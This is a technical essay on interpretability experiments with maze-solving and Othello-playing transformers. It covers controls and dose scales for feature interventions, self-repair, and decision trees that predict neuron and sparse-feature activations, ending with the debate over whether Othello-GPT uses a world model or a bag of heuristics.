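| Box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

These edits had an advantage over one at the path marker because the researchers changed the vectors for the squares in question and repeated the "never" edit at every step, so the agent could not recompute its original plan from the board. The results suggest that the failures in mazes came from the choice of direction or position, not from a general weakness of linear probes.

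### Controls for an intervention

The random vectors in the Sokoban study are also a reason for caution about Stan's 35%. They sent the agent along the long route in about 30% of levels on average, but the standard deviations between vectors were 33 to 38 percentage points, so some evidently worked very often and others hardly ever.

The two percentages aren't directly comparable. Those Sokoban levels had two obvious routes, so disrupting one could easily send the agent down the other, while a maze model has to cross one particular wall. Stan's chance level is probably lower than 30%, but Spies and colleagues report no random or unrelated edits that would establish it. For each connection feature, useful controls are:

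- Activate the feature of a distant connection that does not affect the route. If the path often changes anyway, the edits are disrupting the model in general.
- Add a random direction with the same length as the real edit. This shows how often a disturbance of that size produces the expected path by accident.
- Use strengths that the feature reaches in ordinary mazes, and try several of them.
- Repeat the edit with different endpoints and a reshuffled list, because an edit can be harmless in one context and change the output in another.

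To compare strengths across features, researchers can use the scale proposed by Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. Let *a* be the feature's value in the current run and *a*′ its value in a matched run where the passage has the opposite state. Setting the feature to *v* gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the feature unchanged, and −1 gives it exactly the value from the other run. Ahmad and colleagues argue that zeroing a component often gives a different dose for every input. Connection features largely avoid this problem because they are normally zero when the passage is absent, so removing one has a dose of −1. If Terry's feature for (4,4) and (4,5) is normally 4.7 when the passage is present, adding it with a value of 10 has a dose of about −3.3, which is much larger than a realistic change.

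An intervention of realistic strength can still produce an unrealistic activation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common types of intervention, and even unedited SAE reconstructions, moved activations away from their natural distribution. They consider this shift harmless for many purposes if later computations ignore it, but it can also activate parts of the network that are normally inactive.

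They demonstrate the danger using a network with three hidden units and two classes of input, A and B. To turn a B into an A, they add the difference between the average A and the average B. The network then answers "A" for both B inputs, but for one of them the answer depends entirely on the third unit, which is inactive for every natural A. The edit has the expected effect, but it does not show how the network normally recognises an A.

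Adding a connection feature in the maze experiment carries the same risk, because two active connection features at one semicolon are unnatural, however strong the added one is. Replacing a semicolon's connection feature with a different one would keep the usual number. If replacements succeeded about as often as additions, an unnatural pathway would be a less likely explanation for the new paths.

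### What a failed edit leaves open

If a model keeps its old path after a researcher zeroes a connection feature, the model may not use that feature to choose the path. Or it may have a second copy of the information, for instance at the cell tokens, and either copy may be enough. In that case, the path would change only if the researcher removed both copies. The researcher can test this by also replacing the activations at the connection's other tokens.

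Later layers may also make up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even though the models were trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might be expected to encourage backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same effect for individual attention heads across the models' general training text, and describes the repair as imperfect and noisy.

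Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this apparent repair is already present before the edit. They asked four language models whether statements were true and found that one or two neurons in each carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They then varied these neurons' activity gradually and measured the contributions of 81 later components. Sixty-eight responded roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of those worked against the original signal. When the signal weakened, these 52 opposed it less, which kept the output closer to normal. If maze models have similar opposing components, removing a connection feature would change the path less often than expected from the feature's importance.

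The path is a coarse measure because a next-token probability can change a lot without changing which token is most likely. In the 3×3 swap, the old and new routes split at (0,1), where the old one continues to (1,1) and the new one to (0,2). Comparing the model's scores for these two tokens at several feature strengths could reveal an effect too small to change the path.

Probes on later layers can help show why a removal failed. Suppose a probe at the path marker could decode the passage before the edit. If it still decodes the passage afterwards, the information probably reached the marker by another route. If it now decodes a wall but the path still goes through, the model either does not rely on the marker's map for that step or compensates for the change later.

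## Predicting features from the board: decision trees in Othello models

The trees described so far take a model's features as input and predict a fact about the maze. Researchers studying Othello models have also fitted trees in the opposite direction, using facts about the board to predict when a neuron or feature is active. These trees show what else makes a feature active, whereas the first kind show that a fact can be read from the activations.

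Suppose a maze model has a feature that is active at the semicolon after (0,0) ↔ (0,1) and also, for no obvious reason, after (4,4) ↔ (4,5). A researcher fits a stump for the first connection and draws negative examples only from pairs that share a cell with it. The feature is inactive on all of them, so the stump scores 100%. Even with negatives from all 59 other pairs in a 6×6 grid, it would score 99.2%.

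For the reverse test, the researcher collects every semicolon from many mazes and predicts the feature's strength from the connection just listed. The usual score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat y)^2}{\sum (y - \bar y)^2}$$

where *y* is the feature's strength, $\hat y$ is the tree's prediction and $\bar y$ is the average strength. Perfect predictions give 1, and always predicting the average gives 0. If all 60 connections are equally common and the feature is equally strong after both of its pairs, a tree that tests only for (0,0) ↔ (0,1) has an R² of 0.49. Adding a test for (4,4) ↔ (4,5) raises it to 1 and reveals the feature's other role. This matters for interventions, because switching the feature on to add one passage would probably add the other too.

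The improvement comes from the wider sample and the extra facts. On the same examples, a binary feature and a binary fact predict each other with the same F1 score, because swapping them only exchanges false negatives and false positives.

A feature can also pass the reverse test and fail the original one. If a feature is active only when (0,0) comes before (0,1) in the list, a tree can predict it with an exact rule, but a stump on that feature misses half of the connection's appearances.

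### Rules for individual neurons

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, fitted decision trees to predict the activations of Othello-GPT's MLP neurons, 2,048 per layer, from 320 yes-or-no facts about the game: whether each square was "mine", "yours" or empty, which square was played last, and which discs that move flipped. Each leaf predicts a level of activation rather than a yes or no. They used 6,000 games, a depth limit of four and at least 50 examples per leaf.

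In layer 5 (the sixth of eight, counting from 0), 913 neurons, or 45% of the layer, had an R² above 0.7, though a tree could meet that cutoff and still leave almost 30% of the variation unexplained. Trees that used the model's representation of the board, read through linear probes, performed about as well as trees that used the true board.

The trees also outperformed two simpler methods. Lasso is a linear regression with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero, and RIPPER learns a list of if-then rules for whether a neuron is on. The advantage over lasso is easy to explain if neurons respond to combinations. Suppose a neuron is active only when three independent facts all hold, each with probability *p*. The best weighted sum of the three facts then has

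$$R^2 = \frac{3p^2}{1 + p + p^2}$$

which is only 0.23 for *p* = 1/3, while a tree of depth three reaches 1. This doesn't explain the advantage over RIPPER, which can also learn combinations.

Combinations are what the rules of Othello require. A move to square *s* is legal if *s* is empty and, in at least one of eight directions *d*, a line of one or more opposing discs ends in one of the player's own:

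$$\text{legal}(s) = \text{empty}(s) \wedge \bigvee_{d}\,\bigvee_{n \ge 1} \big[\text{yours}(s+d) \wedge \dots \wedge \text{yours}(s+nd) \wedge \text{mine}(s+(n+1)d)\big]$$

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and *n* is the number of discs the move captures along the line. Each line involves *n* + 2 facts. A path through a tree of depth four has at most four tests, so it can fully describe a line with one or two captured discs but not one with three.

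Singh and colleagues converted the trees into rules of the same form. Each path to a leaf with high activation becomes an AND of its tests, and the neuron's full rule is the OR of those paths. One such AND might be "C0 is empty and D1 is yours and E2 is mine", which describes a capture along a diagonal. Their software can then list the neurons whose rules a given board pattern satisfies.

These rules describe when a neuron is active, but not what it writes to the residual stream. Of the four neurons whose activity best matched "G2 was flipped", two wrote "G2 is yours" and the other two did something else.

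### Removing the neurons for one pattern

Singh and colleagues tested whether the rules captured what the neurons do by replacing neurons with their trees' predictions, across several layers at a time. They replaced only neurons with an R² above 0.7, and legal-move accuracy stayed high. Accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average activation, especially in layers 5 and 6. Spies and colleagues had used a similar method in 2022, replacing a network module with trees.

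A finer test targeted one pattern at a time. For each of the 60 squares where a player can move, the researchers chose two patterns that each made the move legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They randomly made one the target and the other the control, and zeroed the neurons whose rules matched the target. They then compared positions that contained only the target pattern with positions that contained only the control. For the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 area, the results were:

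| Fall in the legal move's probability | Target pattern | Control pattern | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% | 4.4 |
| Below 5% | 23.9% | 4.0% | 6.0 |
| Below 1% | 7.7% | 0.76% | 10.1 |

The tenfold ratio is for the strictest measure, which even the target cases seldom met. The average fall in probability was 0.062 for the target and 0.031 for the control, only a factor of two. So the neurons matter more for their own patterns, but the model usually has some other basis for predicting the move. Part of that basis may be a third line that also made the move legal, since Singh and colleagues describe no filter for such cases.

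A second copy of the board is a less likely explanation. When the researchers removed the directions that their linear probes used at the end of layer 5 and trained new probes, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than guessing among three labels. The model could still have a nonlinear copy, or other neurons could use the same board representation to support the same move.

### Sparse features on a 6×6 board

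Zhang applied reverse trees to sparse features instead of neurons, using a six-layer model of 6×6 Othello. Some of the features came from SAEs and others from transcoders. A transcoder stands in for an MLP, predicting its output from its input through a small number of active features. Legal-move accuracy stayed within 0.33 percentage points of the original 99.62% with any of these SAEs or transcoders in place, so poor reconstruction is unlikely to explain why the trees could not predict some features.

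The trees could use about 700 yes-or-no facts, including the owner of each square, recent moves, flips, the stage of the game and summaries of the legal moves. For each feature, Zhang kept the shallowest tree with an F1 of at least 0.99, or the best one up to depth ten if none reached that score. The thesis gives the counts behind these shares:

| Layer | Transcoder, F1 above 0.99 | Transcoder, F1 above 0.90 | SAE, F1 above 0.99 | SAE, F1 above 0.90 |
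|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1% | 84.9% | 35.8% | 50.2% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 75.7% | 28.2% | 61.1% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 67.5% | 20.7% | 63.8% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 48.7% | 15.4% | 63.5% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 57.6% | 10.2% | 59.1% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 70.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |

Zhang concludes that early layers hold simple features and later layers hold complex ones. But predictability declines steadily across layers only at the strict threshold. At 0.90, the transcoder features become easier to predict again in the last two layers, although many of the trees that predict them are too deep to read comfortably.

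Many of the simple early features also take little computation to derive from the input. One in layer 0 is active until a player plays on square 22 or 27, which can be read from the list of moves. A layer-4 feature for "square 8 holds an opponent's disc" has a lower F1 (0.96) but reflects more computation, since that disc may have changed colour several times.

The F1 scores may also be too high, because Zhang sampled equal numbers of active and inactive examples for each feature. The average working transcoder feature in layer 0 is active on about 2.5% of positions. At that rate, a tree that correctly classifies 99% of active examples and 99% of inactive ones has an F1 of 0.83. Some of the simplest features have trees that make no errors, and those trees would keep their scores.

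Zhang suggests that Singh and colleagues' results were limited because single neurons mix several meanings, and that sparse features overcome this limit. This is plausible, but comparing the two sets of results doesn't establish it. R² measures how well a tree predicts how strongly a neuron activates, while F1 measures only how well it predicts whether a feature is active. Zhang's trees were also deeper, had twice as many facts to choose from and described a smaller game.

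### Missing facts or a weak classifier

When a tree cannot predict a feature, either the rule is too complex for one tree or the list of facts lacks something the feature responds to. Zhang tried to separate these cases by giving the same facts to a random forest of 100 trees. With an F1 of 0.9 as the mark of success, the features divided as follows:

| Successful classifier | Transcoders | SAEs | Likely reason |
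|---|---|---|---|
| Tree and forest | 70.9% | 70.3% | One tree can express the rule. |
| Forest only | 13.3% | 7.7% | The facts are sufficient, but the rule is complex. |
| Neither | 13.1% | 20.0% | The list lacks a relevant fact. |
| Tree only | 2.7% | 2.0% | The forest overfitted, often because the feature was rarely active. |

Zhang concludes that better facts would help more than a stronger classifier. For SAEs, cases where both methods failed were indeed more than twice as common as cases where only the forest succeeded. For transcoders, though, the two were almost equally common.

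The 70.3% for SAEs also conflicts with the per-layer counts, in which only 50% of SAE features had a tree with an F1 above 0.90. Zhang presumably scored the trees differently in the two analyses, so the exact shares are uncertain.

The move list fully determines every activation, so a sufficiently powerful classifier could predict any feature from the moves alone. Calling a fact "missing" after a double failure therefore means only that the list does not contain it in a form that a forest can easily use.

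One good candidate to add is whether a particular square is a legal move. Zhang's facts summarise the number and distribution of legal moves but apparently do not list them square by square, so a forest would have to rebuild the long OR-of-ANDs rule from who owns each square. He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, found many features for specific legal moves in the last MLP of another small Othello model. Adding these facts and refitting would directly test Zhang's diagnosis. If the unexplained features became predictable, that would show the list of facts was the problem.

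Adding the reason a move is illegal might also be useful. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) trained linear probes on Othello-GPT that distinguished moves to occupied squares, moves that captured nothing and moves made out of turn.

### Interventions on a single game

Zhang also tested whether changing features would change the model's predictions. In layer 0, swapping the activations of the features for "the last move was 32" and "the last move was 18" raised the probability of a move legal only after 18 from 0.05% to 14.1% and lowered the probability of moves legal only after 32 from 12.7% to 0.2%.

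Changing the model's representation of the board was harder. Zhang zeroed nine layer-4 transcoder features related to an opponent's disc on square 8. The probability of a move that was legal only without that disc rose from 0.02% to 7.4%, and zeroing an unrelated feature had no such effect. But the probability of the moves that had depended on the disc fell only from 25.7% to 21.8%, so the model still behaved largely as if the disc were there. The same kind of edit in layers 2 and 3 had almost no effect. A fact about one square therefore involved at least nine features, whereas each connection in Terry involved one.

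Zhang ran all six experiments on the same 32-move game and chose the features and positions individually. The results show that some sparse features affect the output, but not how often an edit would work in other games.

### A bag of heuristics or a model of the board

Researchers disagree about what Othello-GPT has learned because some of its neurons follow short, local rules. In a 2024 report, a group of student researchers proposed that the model computes the board with a "bag of heuristics", many independent rules that each cover a small area, instead of one compact algorithm. For example, one neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours" if the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. This rule can be wrong because it ignores who owns B4 and C4, but later layers can correct the mistake.

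*LLMs and World Models, Part 2* compares such a collection of rules to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' positions without a simple account of their motion. It accepts that the model uses its representation of the board to choose moves, but questions whether the representation is abstract, since the rules could not easily adapt to a 10×10 board. This is a fair objection to calling the model's knowledge of Othello general, but a weaker one to the claim that the model has a map of the 8×8 board, the only board it has encountered.

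The dispute involves two computations, updating the board after a move and determining which moves are legal. *MetaOthello* (2026) defines a family of Othello-like games by a starting board, an update rule for the first computation, and a validation rule for the second. The neurons that Singh and colleagues explained best, in layers 5 and 6, mostly serve the validation rule. Finding local rules there is poor evidence of a shortcut, because the correct rule for a legal move is itself an OR of local patterns. The trees also take the true board as input, so they cannot show how the model computes the board.

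The case for heuristics is stronger for the update rule, but the trees explain fewer neurons in the earlier layers, where most of the updating happens. A later post tested one set of update rules, each describing a line of discs to flip by its direction, length and the disc at its far end. The post's author matched neurons to these rules and, for each move, fixed all the other neurons at their average activation. The neurons that were not fixed flipped the right discs no better than a baseline with every neuron fixed, except in later layers, where many neurons remained active.

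This result counts against the idea that those neurons do the flipping alone. Other versions of the heuristics account remain possible, because other rules might work or the matched neurons might depend on the other neurons. The author called the result only mild evidence and did not rule out a bug in the code.

Other readers of the 2024 report questioned the contrast between heuristics and algorithms. Othello-GPT has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so the model cannot update the board one move at a time within a single pass and has to combine information from many moves in parallel. Even an exact algorithm, written out as a parallel circuit, would look like many small local checks.

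He and colleagues traced one such check in their smaller model. An MLP in the second layer combined three features, representing white, black and white moves along one line, to mark the middle disc as flipped. They examined this circuit on one input, so it shows that local rules can contribute to a correct board representation, but not that they account for all of it.

The resulting board is accurate whatever the method. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared linear probes on Othello-GPT with a simplified board on which no disc ever flips. The probes reached 99% accuracy and closed 92% of the gap between this simplified board and a perfect score. The model must therefore track most flips, not only who first played on each square.

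Cao and colleagues found that the probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. Imperfect rules could cause this, but so could the longer move histories that the model has to track late in the game, so these errors do not settle the question either.

Li and colleagues' definition allows a network to contain a world model that explains only part of its behaviour. They cite the Othello model as a network that has a world model but also relies on brittle heuristics. The tree results fit this description. They show that many neurons apply local rules to a represented board, but they do not establish whether similar rules are enough to build that representation.

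### Applying reverse trees to mazes

Researchers could fit a reverse tree to every SAE feature in Stan and Terry. The inputs could include the pair just listed, which cell came first, the entry's place in the list and the nearby passages listed so far. For Stan's general semicolon feature, such a tree could replace separate plots of the feature's strength against list position and connection. Reverse trees might also explain some of the diffuse features that make up much of both SAEs. If neither a tree nor a forest could predict those features, researchers would need to try other inputs.

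A legal step in a maze follows the same kind of rule as a legal move in Othello. The path can continue to cell *v* if

$$\text{legal}(v) = \bigvee_{c \in N(v)} \big[\text{current}(c) \wedge \text{passage}(c, v)\big]$$

where *N*(*v*) is the set of up to four grid neighbours of *v*, and current(*c*) means that the path has reached *c*. A shallow tree could recover much of this rule from a feature for legal steps. The correct step is harder, because it depends on the whole route to the target. A tree and a forest could both fail on a feature for the correct step until the researcher added a derived fact, such as whether *v* lies on that route.

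The main difference is that facts about the Othello board keep changing. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) emphasises how dynamic the board is. One move can flip several discs, and every "mine" becomes "yours" when the turn passes to the other player, so a copy of an earlier board is soon out of date. In the circuit that He and colleagues traced, the model had to reverse the ownership of discs when it retrieved them from the opponent's last move.

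A maze's passages stay the same from the first entry in the list to the last step of the path, so once Stan or Terry has combined two cells at a semicolon, it never has to update that information. The connection trees therefore don't show that either model can keep a changing map up to date. An Othello tree that predicts features from the current owners of discs tests that harder ability. In a maze, the closest equivalent to the discs' current owners is the current cell of the path, which changes at every step.

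The maze's fixed passages make interventions simpler, though. Researchers can leave one edit in place for the whole path because the altered maze stays the same. In Othello, the next move changes the altered board, so researchers would have to work out which discs that move flips before judging the model's later predictions.
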